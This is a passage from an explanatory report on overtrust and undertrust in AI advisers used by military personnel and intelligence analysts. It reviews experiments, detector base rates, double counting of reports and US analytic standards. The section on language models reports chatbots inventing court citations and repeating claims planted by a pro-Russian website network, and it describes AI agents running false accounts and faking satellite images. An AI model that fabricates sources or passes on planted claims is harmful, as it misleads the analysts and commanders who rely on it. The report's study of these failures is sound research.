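The small difference also suggests that politeness was not the main reason people deferred. The humanoid and the talking box thanked participants who changed their minds and repeated their objections to those who did not, but the text display did neither and had nearly as much influence.

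### Was it reasonable to change one's mind?

When two advisers disagree on a question with two possible answers, one of them must be right, and if their errors are independent, it is more likely to be the one with the better record. A student who is correct 72% of the time should therefore accept the answer of a robot that is correct 90% of the time, because the robot would be right in about 78% of their disagreements. She should keep her own answer if the robot is guessing.

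The participants did not know which kind of robot they had. On average, those in the second study rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.8 out of 5 and their own as 2.9, so it made sense for them to change their answers. Participants also changed their answers mostly when they were unsure. In the first study, students who changed their answers had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept them.

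Holbrook and colleagues found that people who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to follow it, and concluded that trust in its competence had influenced their decisions. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had deferred to the robot may have rated it highly to make sense of what they had done, as Wagner suspected of the volunteers in the staged fire.

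The warning did not help participants much either, because any adviser can make mistakes. It would have changed the best choice only if it had included this adviser's error rate.

The robot disagreed with the student half of the time. A student who knew she was usually right could have inferred from this that the robot was guessing, but one who thought she was guessing herself could have inferred nothing, because even a perfect robot would disagree with a guesser half of the time. Twelve rounds also provided little evidence. A robot that was right 90% of the time would have about a one in six chance of disagreeing with a 72% accurate student in at least six of the rounds.

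The robot was guessing, so participants did overtrust it. But the staged fire was a stronger test of whether people ignore evidence that a machine is faulty, because nobody in this experiment saw the robot make an obvious mistake. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, and people who are unsure what they saw might defer just as often to a human stranger.

Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble military targeting and was not especially stressful. Participants said they had taken it seriously, although the second study's sample excluded anyone who did not say so. UC Merced quotes Holbrook describing the project's subject more broadly, as risky decisions made under uncertainty with unreliable AI, and its release extends the findings to police officers, paramedics and even people buying a house. Unlike a house buyer, who can ask for a survey, Holbrook's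 participants had only their memory of a picture shown for less than a second.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report an online experiment that gave participants something to check. It included about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only city dwellers.

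Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, a judgement like the one Patriot crews got wrong in 2003. A guide showed how the two sides' aircraft differed in wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The aircraft's features were partly hidden in the first five rounds, and one feature could be completely hidden in the harder last five, so the picture might not be enough to identify the aircraft.

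After the first answer, most rounds brought a recommendation, and the participant could change her answer. The recommendations varied in three ways:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained.
- It was right or wrong.

These make eight combinations. In a ninth condition no advice arrived and the first answer stood.

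Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice, compared with about 30% of all rounds in Holbrook's first study and 35% in the second. Holbrook's figures of 58% and 67% are higher because they cover only rounds in which the robot disagreed with the participant. The rates over all rounds are comparable because Horowitz and Kahn's advice was right about half of the time whatever the participant had answered, so it contradicted participants about as often as Holbrook's robot did.

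The remaining gap has several possible causes. Holbrook's participants had to rely on memory, whereas Horowitz and Kahn's could compare a picture of the aircraft with the guide, at least in the easier rounds. Holbrook's robots introduced themselves and explained the task, while Horowitz and Kahn's advisers appeared only as a line or two of text. Holbrook's participants had also just seen pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, which may have made them more anxious to get a second opinion. Neither experiment put anyone in real danger, and Horowitz and Kahn's participants did not fire even a simulated weapon.

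### Too little reliance as well as too much

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They scored each participant's background in AI by combining two quiz questions with measures of familiarity and experience, such as whether the person could program. Holding other characteristics constant, they estimated how often people with different scores would change their answers after advice from an AI. The rate was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the highest.

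They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. On this reading, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot can judge when to use it. The first group's mistake is algorithm aversion, a form of undertrust in which people reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that they should follow it.

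How often people changed their answers is not enough to establish this. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so someone who rarely changed her answer may have been ignoring good advice or bad advice. The most knowledgeable people changed their answers even less often than the least knowledgeable, so a low rate cannot be taken as aversion in one group and good judgement in the other without further evidence.

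Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who had done badly in the practice rounds and later changed an answer after an algorithm's advice. Those with little background in AI ended up with the right answer about 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, while those with the most background did so nearly 70% of the time. The knowledgeable participants were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, but there were few of them. About three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32 on a 0 to 1 scale of AI background, and only 25 of the 9,000 got full marks on both quiz questions.

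Participants' low skill at the task also suggests undertrust. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct out of five, with a standard deviation of 1.21. Tossing a coin would give an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12. Most people were close to guessing, so an adviser described as extensively tested would probably do better than they did. Yet participants kept their own answers in more than half of the rounds in which an adviser contradicted them. Given what they had been told, many relied on the advice too little. The advice was actually right only half of the time, so a guesser neither gained nor lost by following it.

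Doing well in practice made participants less likely to change their answers after advice from an AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed more than 25% of their answers, while those who got every round right changed 18%. Random guessing would produce similar practice scores, so some participants with perfect scores were probably just lucky.

The description of the adviser had little effect. With other factors held constant, people changed their answers only 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI had finished its testing than when it had not. Participants who were generally sceptical of AI hardly distinguished between the two cases, while those who trusted AI more responded differently to them. If people's trust had been well calibrated, the difference would have been larger, at least among those who could not do the task themselves.

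### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for junior military personnel because the two groups should perform similarly at identifying aircraft. They later tested this with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), they gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

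The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. They also followed wrong advice from an AI less often, in 3.9% of easier rounds versus 9.0% for the public, according to Kahn and colleagues. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

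The true difference may be larger, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. Cadets probably gave more right first answers and so had more chances to abandon one, but they did so less than half as often.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whereas testing made little difference to the comparison group. Calibrated trust should produce the cadets' pattern, although the descriptions did not indicate whether a particular recommendation was right.

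Kahn and colleagues report undertrust, the rejection of correct advice, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. They conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. This conclusion is open to doubt because the figures seem to include every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 1,560 such rounds, and the paper reports 1,592. Participants who were already right and received correct advice had no reason to change their answers, but would have been counted as rejecting the advice.

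If half of the recommendations were correct, the same counts imply that cadets switched to a right answer in roughly 11% of the rounds with correct advice, and the public in roughly 10%. But cadets had fewer wrong answers to correct, so they may have accepted useful corrections more readily than the public did.

Undertrust matters because rejecting a machine's correct output can also kill people. In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

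The researchers suggest that military education, including instruction in AI, may explain the cadets' results, but say they cannot prove it. One of their findings counts against the part about AI. The cadets scored much higher on background in AI, but in the analysis of wrong advice, being a cadet predicted whether a person followed the advice and AI background did not.

Other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets all attended one American academy, and the public came from nine countries. Cadets received a small amount of course credit, and may have felt that a test of aircraft identification reflected on their future profession. Comparing first-year with final-year cadets, or cadets randomly assigned to take or skip a course on AI, would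 give better evidence about the effect of training.

The experiment measured only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. Participants always made a first judgement before seeing the AI's advice, so nobody could miss an aircraft because the AI had failed to flag it. This order may also protect against wrong advice, since people can compare the advice with their first answer. An analyst whose screen shows a labelled box from the start has no earlier answer to compare it with.

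### Advice without a right answer

Cadets were easier to influence on a question of values. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months during a course on military strategy. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets in a simulated command centre.

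At the end, the cadets faced an imaginary war and chose among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, which would save every civilian but kill 6 million people, to sacrificing all the civilians, which would kill 4 million. After a cadet had chosen, the adviser recommended in writing that he minimise total deaths. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, even if more people died overall.

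| Adviser | Changed after the first recommendation | Of those, changed again after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 of 21 (48%) | 10 of 10 |
| Robot | 20 of 41 (49%) | 18 of 20 |

The robot and the human had almost the same influence, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be up to about 25 percentage points in either direction. Cadets advised by the robot were more willing to question their adviser's standing. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Very few cadets in either group said they had simply done what the adviser asked.

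These changes are not evidence of overtrust, because the dilemma has no correct answer to measure the advice against. Tossell and colleagues also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. About a third finished with a choice that protected civilians more than their original one, and only one cadet finished with a less protective choice. The second recommendation may have had the greater effect because it came last or because it matched what many cadets already believed about a soldier's duty.

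The machine adviser still influenced cadets after they had worked with it for three months. That matters for analysts, who would use the same software every day. But those months did not include a planned series of mistakes by the adviser, so the experiment cannot show whether experience teaches people when to doubt it.

None of these experiments tested the kind of advice a language model can give. The robots in the drone experiments drew on a library of prepared remarks, the advisers in the aircraft experiments gave a one-word identification with a description of their testing, and the moral advice the cadets received followed a fixed sequence. A language model can invent reasons for a wrong identification and answer objections to it, which might make its errors more persuasive or give a careful analyst more to check.

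Most participants were also students or members of the public. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied more experienced people. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he examined what makes military personnel trust AI in strategic decisions. According to his conference abstract, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge hypothetical options whose features vary at random.

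This method can show which features officers say would earn their trust, but not whether they would accept a wrong identification from a system with those features. Stated trust and behavior can differ widely. On Kahn and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale of trust in AI, the West Point cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets.

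## How analysts come to overtrust information

Participants in the drone and aircraft experiments got advice directly from the adviser, but an intelligence analyst often sees a machine's output third-hand, in someone else's report that does not mention the machine. Information overtrust means giving a report or machine output more weight than its source, processing and independence justify. An analyst can make this mistake without having any opinion of the software, because he may not know that software was involved.

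### From sensor to briefing

Suppose a radar satellite takes an image of a vehicle park, and software labels one of the vehicles a missile launcher. The table gives a made-up example of how this information might change on its way to a commander.

| Step | What the next person receives | What the next person no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A radar image of parked vehicles | Anything that terrain or a camouflage net hid |
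| Automated detection | A box labelled "launcher" | How close the software came to a different label |
| Fusion with other reports | "Two reports place a launcher at the site" | That both reports rest on the same image |
| Summary | "A launcher is at the site" | Who observed what, and what they only inferred |
| Assessment | "The enemy is likely to fire soon" | How much of the judgement depends on one box |

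Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images are uncertain even before any software analyzes them. SAR uses a moving aircraft or satellite to imitate a very large antenna, which lets it work at long range and in any weather. *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2008) lists some of the resulting distortions. Objects may appear the wrong size, distances can be wrong, and smooth surfaces may break up into bright and dark dots.

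The enemy may also have put a fake launcher in the vehicle park. According to ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, a decoy that looks like a tank to the eye can look like something else on radar. The Danish armed forces tested this difference with the company in June 2026. ICEYE sells radar images, so it has an interest in the comparison. But if it is right, an analyst needs to know which kind of sensor detected the launcher before judging whether it might be a dummy, and the label "launcher" alone doesn't include that information.

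A typical detector gives each vehicle a score and draws a box around any that passes a threshold. A vehicle that barely passes gets the same box as one that passes easily, unless the display also shows the score.

The label may also mean something different from what the reader assumes. In *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper describe a real incident on a US aircraft carrier training off Virginia. A junior sailor reported a dangerous aircraft or missile to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising, from what he knew of the threat's whereabouts, that it could not be in that area. The ship's software gave every contact the most dangerous label that it could not rule out. The sailor did not know about this setting, so he reported a possible threat as an actual one.

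### When most alerts are wrong

Someone who knows a detector's error rates can still misread its output. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images show a launcher. The detector catches 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other images. It raises 95 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so 16% of its 590 alerts are right.

The 95% figure is the share of launchers that trigger an alert, but the analyst needs the share of alerts that point to a real launcher. If he confuses the two, he will think each alert is about six times more likely to be right than it is. The false missile symbols on Patriot screens in 2003 posed the same problem, because friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. The next table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

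| Change | Alerts | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590 | 95 (16%) |
| The detector catches every launcher | 595 | 100 (17%) |
| It raises false alarms on 1% of images instead of 5% | 194 | 95 (49%) |
| 1,000 of the images show a launcher instead of 100 | 1,400 | 950 (68%) |

Reducing false alarms makes alerts much more reliable, while improving the catch rate has little effect. The last row shows that an alert from the same software is much more likely to be correct at a missile base than in open country. To judge how much to trust an alert, an analyst therefore needs some idea of how common launchers are in the area being searched, as well as the detector's test results.

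The alerts are still useful because they narrow 10,000 images to 590, each with a 16% chance of showing a launcher, compared with 1% across the full set. The other 9,410 images contain only five launchers, though these may be the ones the enemy has hidden best. The harm comes when someone reports an alert as a "launcher" without giving the 16% probability.

### Counting one report twice

Analysts rarely rely on a single alert. A second report that agrees with the first should make them more confident, but how much more depends on whether one report could have been wrong without the other.

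Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. A report that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or 31%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise them to 16 to 9, or 64%. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 31%. An analyst who mistakes the copy for an independent report will put the probability at 64%, and one who makes the same mistake with two copies will put it at 88%.

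The launcher alert works the same way. An alert is 19 times as likely on an image with a launcher as on one without (95% against 5%), so it turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, which is the 16% from before. Suppose the satellite takes another image a few seconds later and the detector raises another alert. Multiplying the odds by 19 again gives 78%. But if a fuel lorry with a long tank triggered a false alert in one image, it will probably do so in the next. The multiplier for the second alert should therefore be somewhere between 1 and 19, and often nobody has measured it.

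Copies are hard to recognise because people reword them. One agency may describe the image in its own report, a second agency may cite that report, and a journalist may publish what an official told him about it. An analyst who finds all three has one observation in three forms. He needs the provenance of each, the record of where it came from and what people and software did to it.

Analysts would also be wrong to treat every report that agrees with another as a copy of it. If a radio intercept and a radar image independently point to a launcher, an analyst who ignores one of them leaves the probability of a launcher at 31% when the evidence supports 64%.

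### Source grades and the American standards

Intelligence services had ways to record doubt long before they had image classifiers. NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source's reliability, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and a number for the information's credibility, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that the grader cannot judge. Because the two grades are separate, a grader can mark a rumour as unlikely even when its source is reliable.

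Machine output fits this scheme badly. A single letter sums up a source's record, but a detector may perform well in desert and poorly in forest. If a trusted satellite took the image and untested software labelled the vehicle in it, the letter may rate the satellite rather than the software. A report can also receive a 1 because an unrecognized copy of it looks like confirmation.

The United States has written standards for finished intelligence assessments. According to the National Intelligence University, the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction contained unexplained statements of confidence. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require reviews of analysts' methods in 2004, and a directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American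 intelligence agencies, replaced that directive with *Analytic Standards* (2015), which it has since amended.

The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and consider other explanations. It also defines terms of likelihood as probability ranges, so "very unlikely" means 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%, and "likely" 55 to 80%.

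These definitions make an assessment clearer without making it more accurate. After one report, the claim in the example has a 31% probability, and the analyst should call it "unlikely". If he then counts a copy as a second report, he will call it "likely", using the word exactly as the directive requires. With the two satellite images, the same error changes the assessment of the launcher from "very unlikely" to "likely".

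A companion directive on sourcing would help a careful reader catch this. ODNI requires numbered endnotes and descriptions for the sources an analyst cites directly. But if two endnotes cite reports from different agencies that rest on the same image, the reader has to trace both reports back to discover that.

McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst, describes a more basic gap in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024), which he wrote on a fellowship at Harvard. He notes that ICD 203 does not mention technology explicitly, but its requirement that analysts describe their "methodologies" is broad enough to cover AI. However, analysts may not know when or how someone used AI to produce the findings they rely on, so they may be unable to disclose it.

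McMahon also lists what a generative AI tool would have to do for its user to meet two of the directive's nine detailed standards. It would have to cite documents so that the analyst could repeat the search, mark exact quotations, and separate facts from its own descriptions of them. It would also have to update its assumptions when it received new information and explain its choice of one hypothesis over another. He derives the list from the directive's wording and does not report testing a real tool against it.

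ODNI now has a standard that applies when analysts knowingly quote an AI. Federal News Network reports that the standard, signed in December 2024, sets out how to cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI, and MeriTalk reports that it covers generative tools. Babel Street, a company that sells software for open-source intelligence, reproduces one of the standard's examples. The example names a chatbot platform and gives the full prompt, a request for a report on Beijing with "citations from National Geographic".

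Recording the prompt given to a chatbot is better than recording nothing, but the chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the next day, and the prompt does not show which documents shaped the answer. The chatbot may also invent citations when asked for them. Another analyst who paraphrases the finished report may leave out the description of where the information came from.

### Imagery analysts and a fallible detector

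Two experiments from the University of Haifa tested how trained analysts use a detector that sometimes marks the wrong objects. In the earlier one, 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force looked at radar images and clicked on every object they thought was a target (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2007, *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system on image analyst performance*). Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of military targets and distractors.

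In half of the blocks, red rectangles marked objects that a simulated detector had picked out. Setter and colleagues told the analysts beforehand whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the marked objects were real targets. Each block of 12 images had a matching block of mirror images without rectangles, so the researchers could compare the same analysts on similar images with and without the aid.

| Marked objects that were targets | Targets found, without and with the aid | Distractors called targets, without and with the aid |
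|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6%, 71.0% | 17.7%, 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1%, 68.6% | 23.6%, 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9%, 52.4% | 25.8%, 20.8% |

With the best detector, analysts found 13 more of every 100 targets but also accepted about 10 more of every 100 distractors. With the worst, they accepted fewer distractors and missed more targets. The detector changed how readily analysts called something a target, but the researchers found no reliable change in how well they could tell targets from distractors.

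These analysts adjusted their trust to the reliability they had been told about, which most of the public in the aircraft experiment hardly did, but they adjusted it crudely. When only a third of the detector's rectangles were right, they found fewer targets than they did with no detector. Setter and colleagues do not separate the results for marked and unmarked objects, so it is unclear whether the analysts rejected real targets because of the rectangles or became stricter about everything.

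When targets are rare, greater readiness to report them also produces more false alarms for each additional target found. If analysts behaved the same way with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, the 80% detector would help them find 13 more launchers but lead them to report about 950 more harmless vehicles. In practice, a detector that is right 80% of the time in a laboratory would be right less often in such a setting, and analysts would probably become stricter about reporting targets if someone told them this.

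The results also depend on how well the blocks matched. Without the aid, the same 12 people found between 57.6% and 69.1% of targets across blocks. With it, they found almost as many when it was 50% reliable as when it was 80% reliable. Most of the apparent difference between the two detectors comes from the unaided blocks. If those blocks differed by chance, the effect of the better detector is smaller than it looks.

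In the 2008 study, 25 expert analysts examined 72 images with a detector that was right about 80% of the time and missed about one target in five. The researchers told them to inspect every vehicle, whether or not the detector had marked it. The researchers then recorded the eye movements of nine analysts during a shorter version of the task. These analysts spent more time on the vehicles the detector had marked and never looked at about 6% of the vehicles.

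Setter and colleagues call this finding troubling, and it shows how an expert can make an error of omission while trying to follow instructions. It does not show that the detector caused the omissions, because the researchers did not record eye movements when analysts worked without one. They think the analysts lost track, since the analysts also looked at some vehicles twice.

Some displays offered a side window with an optical photograph, a radar image and sketches of each type of vehicle. The window did not improve accuracy. Most analysts said they opened it only when they felt unsure, so it does little to prevent mistakes they make when they feel sure.

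### Does explaining the advice help?

Stephen Hood of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, tested whether the way advice is presented affects how people use it. In one set of experiments, reported in *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood 2023), members of the public played film executives and used posters to decide which films to make. They earned five cents for each choice that matched the majority's and lost five cents for each that did not. An AI adviser gave recommendations in words or as percentages, and for some people the format changed after the practice rounds.

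Hood also made some participants feel like experts by giving them tips that helped with a quiz, while others received useless tips. Those who did not feel like experts accepted significantly more of the AI's recommendations when the format had changed. This extra reliance had no good basis, because a new format is not evidence that a recommendation is right. It would be a concern if a software update had the same effect on new analysts, but choosing films by their posters is very different from analysing intelligence, and the task's only standard for a right answer was popular opinion.

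A second set of experiments used experienced professionals and a task closer to their work, counting features in images or documents. Some saw only the AI's top answer. Others saw the results of six algorithms, with statistics on how well each fitted the data. The professionals who saw more detail were more accurate. They also said they had relied on the AI more, but their answers showed they had not. People were even more accurate when they could choose how much detail to see, whichever version they chose.

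This is encouraging because the extra detail seems to have helped people do the task without making them defer. It also means an agency cannot learn how much its analysts rely on a tool by asking them.

### Language models, fakes and planted stories

The detectors in the Haifa experiments only drew outlines around objects, but a language model writes sentences, and a reader can easily mistake its interpretation for an observation. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance team that watches a suspected spy run through stop lights, drive the wrong way up a one-way street and pull over. A model might summarise this as driving "evasively". That motive is an inference, because a lost or drunk driver might do the same. If it later emerges that the suspect was not in the car, an analyst who has the original details can reinterpret them, while one who has only the summary may not realise how much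 of it depended on the suspect being there.

American agencies already use such tools. McMahon cites a chatbot that the CIA built to help analysts with open-source material, and AI that the FBI uses to sort tips from the public. But PNNL (2025), a US government laboratory, wrote that earlier research had not established how analysts use a model's statements of uncertainty, or how these statements affect trust and reliance. It was planning to interview analysts to find out.

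The best-known failures come from other professions. McMahon cites the 2023 case of a lawyer who used ChatGPT in a lawsuit against an airline and submitted court decisions it had made up. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, but few readers of a classified briefing have the same incentive to look up its sources. McMahon also cites studies of recruiters and other office workers, in which AI improved some people's work while others let it replace their own judgement and did worse.

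An adversary can exploit the same weakness by publishing false stories for chatbots to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in about a third of its tests. Every question concerned a claim the network had spread, so the rate for ordinary questions should be much lower. A chatbot may also repeat such a claim because no better source has covered the subject. The test shows that planted claims can reach users of public chatbots, but it did not involve intelligence analysts or the tools their agencies run.

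Planting works through the double counting described above. If 50 websites carry the same story in different words, a model that searches the web may report that many sources agree. An analyst who checks two or three of these sites will find that they exist and support the summary.

Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, expects this to get much worse. He warns that AI agents can each run thousands of false accounts, write news articles with invented sources, and produce satellite images of military deployments that never happened. US planners use social media and online news to judge what civilians think, so their own AI systems could make recommendations about a population that exists only online. Krohley says that Chinese state actors already run influence operations this way, but he names no specific operation or intelligence assessment that a fake distorted.

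His warning is plausible, but it should carry less weight than the chatbot tests or the invented court decisions, which outsiders could check. None of these examples shows a false claim passing an agency's own checks and reaching a briefing. An agency that found such a case might well keep it secret, so a shortage of public examples would not be strong evidence that this does not happen.

A fake satellite image would also be harder to catch than a detector's mistake, because the detector could label the launcher in it correctly, the summary could be faithful, and the analyst could choose the right word for how confident he was. Only checking where the image came from or observing the site separately would reveal the fake.

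### When analysts refuse useful tools

These reasons for doubt could make analysts too distrustful. MITRE (2024), a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, warns that people who distrust an AI tool will work around it or refuse to use it however well it performs. Dstl also reports that expensive systems went unused because nobody trusted them enough.

Analysts who refuse software still make their own errors, which can be large. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, describes a test of a program called TIDE, which learns from the reports an analyst marks as interesting and ranks the rest. The participants, postgraduate students and some Dstl staff, searched more than 450 invented reports of intercepted communications for a terrorist plot. Most of the messages came from civilians or the military police.

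| | Without TIDE | With TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that participants scored themselves | 65% | 18–22% |
| Accuracy across five levels of risk | 0.59–0.74 | 0.63–0.88 |
| Consistency with own earlier scores (1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.68 |

TIDE users also finished 59 minutes sooner on average. When they could also see their group's decisions, their accuracy rose to between 0.66 and 0.92. People without the program left about a third of the reports unscored, so working without it did not mean they considered every report.

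TIDE could still cause omissions, because users may deliberately leave low-ranked reports unread and the ranking depends on what they found interesting at the start. If an analyst begins with the wrong suspect, the program may put the reports about the right one at the bottom. Its designers reduced this risk by making it lean towards ranking reports too high. CREST says that TIDE users identified a larger share of the relevant reports, but it does not say how many important ones they missed. The test showed the value of a working program, but it did not include a faulty version, so it is unknown whether users would notice a fault.

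Dorton and Harper asked people with experience of naval intelligence about an event at work that had changed their trust in an AI tool. They gathered nine stories, four about gaining trust and five about losing it. People's understanding of the tool mattered in eight of the stories, including all five about losing trust, while errors and false alarms came up in only three of those five. Nine remembered incidents cannot show how common these patterns are, but they suggest that analysts can keep trusting a tool that makes mistakes if they understand the mistakes.

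In two of the stories about gaining trust, people partly relied on the tool's reputation. One analyst trusted the tool a little before using it because a respected team already trusted it. That is reasonable if the team had tested the tool, but if each member had relied on the others' opinion, trusting their agreement was another case of counting one report several times.

Distrust can also spread from a tool to the people who use it. After the false alarm on the aircraft carrier, the tactical action officer stopped trusting the sailor, his supervisor and their whole section. They needed nearly half the deployment to win back his trust, and the sailor became afraid to make firm calls. Dorton and Harper point out that the officer might have hesitated over a real threat during that time.

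People are sometimes right to refuse to rely on a machine. MITRE describes a prediction program that worked well when it had enough data, but real operations could never supply enough, so its users lost trust in it and the organisation cancelled the project. Counting that as undertrust would be a mistake, because the program's laboratory performance was weak evidence of its value in the field.

One man who collected signals intelligence had learned how his system worked and knew that it was good at pointing out signals worth examining but poor at identifying them. He therefore used it to find signals and identified them himself.

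## Fortitude and other safeguards proposed for analysts

The man who used his system only to find signals had devised that safeguard himself, because he knew the system's weaknesses. Few analysts can learn every tool that well, so developers have proposed safeguards that rely less on individual experience. One is Fortitude, a system for ISR analysts. There appears to be no public description of who is developing it, what it measures, how it intervenes or whether anyone has tested it.

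Other proposals are better documented, and the US military is paying for research in the area. The Air Force Research Laboratory's list of active contracts includes one worth $1.41 million on "calibrated reliance" in AI (AFRL, 2025). A safeguard works only if it makes analysts accept fewer wrong outputs without rejecting more of the right ones; changing what they say about a machine is not enough.

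### A machine that tracks the analyst's trust

Aptima's *‘TRUST’M’ models human-machine trust to establish, maintain, and repair trust* describes a system that estimates how much a person trusts a machine and adjusts the machine to correct that trust. Aptima, an American company that does research for the armed forces, developed TRUST'M with Carnegie Mellon University under a $1 million award from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation arm. The award-listing website Inknowvation dates this phase to 2022.

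TRUST'M works with ALFRED, an assistant that Aptima built for Army analysts. Chaparro Osman, Rebensky and colleagues (2023), in *Wires Crossed in A Digital World*, explain what ALFRED does. An analyst starts with a priority intelligence requirement, a question that a commander needs answered. The process then has five steps:

1. ALFRED takes keywords from the question, searches a collection of documents and shows the analyst eight articles, ranked by relevance.
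2. The analyst opens, saves, rejects or ignores each article.
3. TRUST'M uses these actions to estimate how competent the analyst thinks ALFRED is.
4. It compares this with its own estimate of ALFRED's competence.
5. If the analyst's trust is too high or too low, TRUST'M predicts which experiences would correct it and changes ALFRED's behaviour to provide them.

Aptima says it has completed the award, but describes the tracking and adjustment as things TRUST'M will do "when fully instantiated". Its announcement includes no test results, so it is not evidence that TRUST'M reduces analysts' errors or even changes their trust.

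The estimate of trust comes from instance-based learning theory. Cleotilde Gonzalez, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, helped develop the theory. It holds that people judge an option by recalling how similar choices turned out, and that they recall recent outcomes most easily. In a simplified version, the latest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it 1/√2, the one before that 1/√3, and so on. The person's estimate of the machine's reliability is the total weight of its successes divided by the total weight of all outcomes.

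Suppose ALFRED has recommended five articles and four were useful, a success rate of 80%. If the useless article came first, the formula predicts that the analyst will estimate ALFRED's reliability at 86%. If it came last, the formula predicts an estimate of 69%, rising to 81% after one more useful article. Two analysts who have seen the same success rate could therefore need opposite corrections.

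But the analyst whose estimate fell to 69% may be right. If he has just started on a new subject that ALFRED handles badly, the latest failure is better evidence than the four earlier successes. TRUST'M can detect an overreaction only if it has an accurate measure of ALFRED's competence at this kind of question. Aptima does not explain how TRUST'M would get one. If the measure were based on which articles the analyst saved, an analyst who saved everything would give ALFRED an excellent score, and TRUST'M would classify his trust as justified.

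An overall estimate of a system's competence can also hide large differences between conditions. Suppose a detector is right 95% of the time in desert and 50% of the time in forest, and two-thirds of the images show desert. It is right 80% of the time overall, but an analyst who always assumes 80% reliability undertrusts it in desert and badly overtrusts it in forest. A safeguard that corrected only the analyst's average trust would correct neither error.

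It is also unclear what ALFRED should do when an analyst trusts it too much. It could show a warning or point out that its search found few good sources. It could also recommend a bad article on purpose to make the analyst more careful, but that would waste the analyst's time and make ALFRED less reliable. Raising trust is risky too, because people may regain trust in a system without evidence that it has improved. In the virtual office, a robot that had got lost regained people's trust with a short message that did not show it had improved.

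### What ALFRED's developers learned from users

Chaparro Osman and colleagues are at least as worried about undertrust as about overtrust. They warn that people who refuse to use a decision aid may spend extra time working around it. They also point out that people can lose trust for the wrong reason, as when someone blames a computer for failing to print, not realising that the internet connection is down.

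To learn how people choose articles, the researchers spent an hour with each of two people who had never used ALFRED. The new design had not been built yet, so participants looked at PowerPoint slides and said what they would click. A researcher then showed the matching slide. The recommendations included four good articles and two poor ones.

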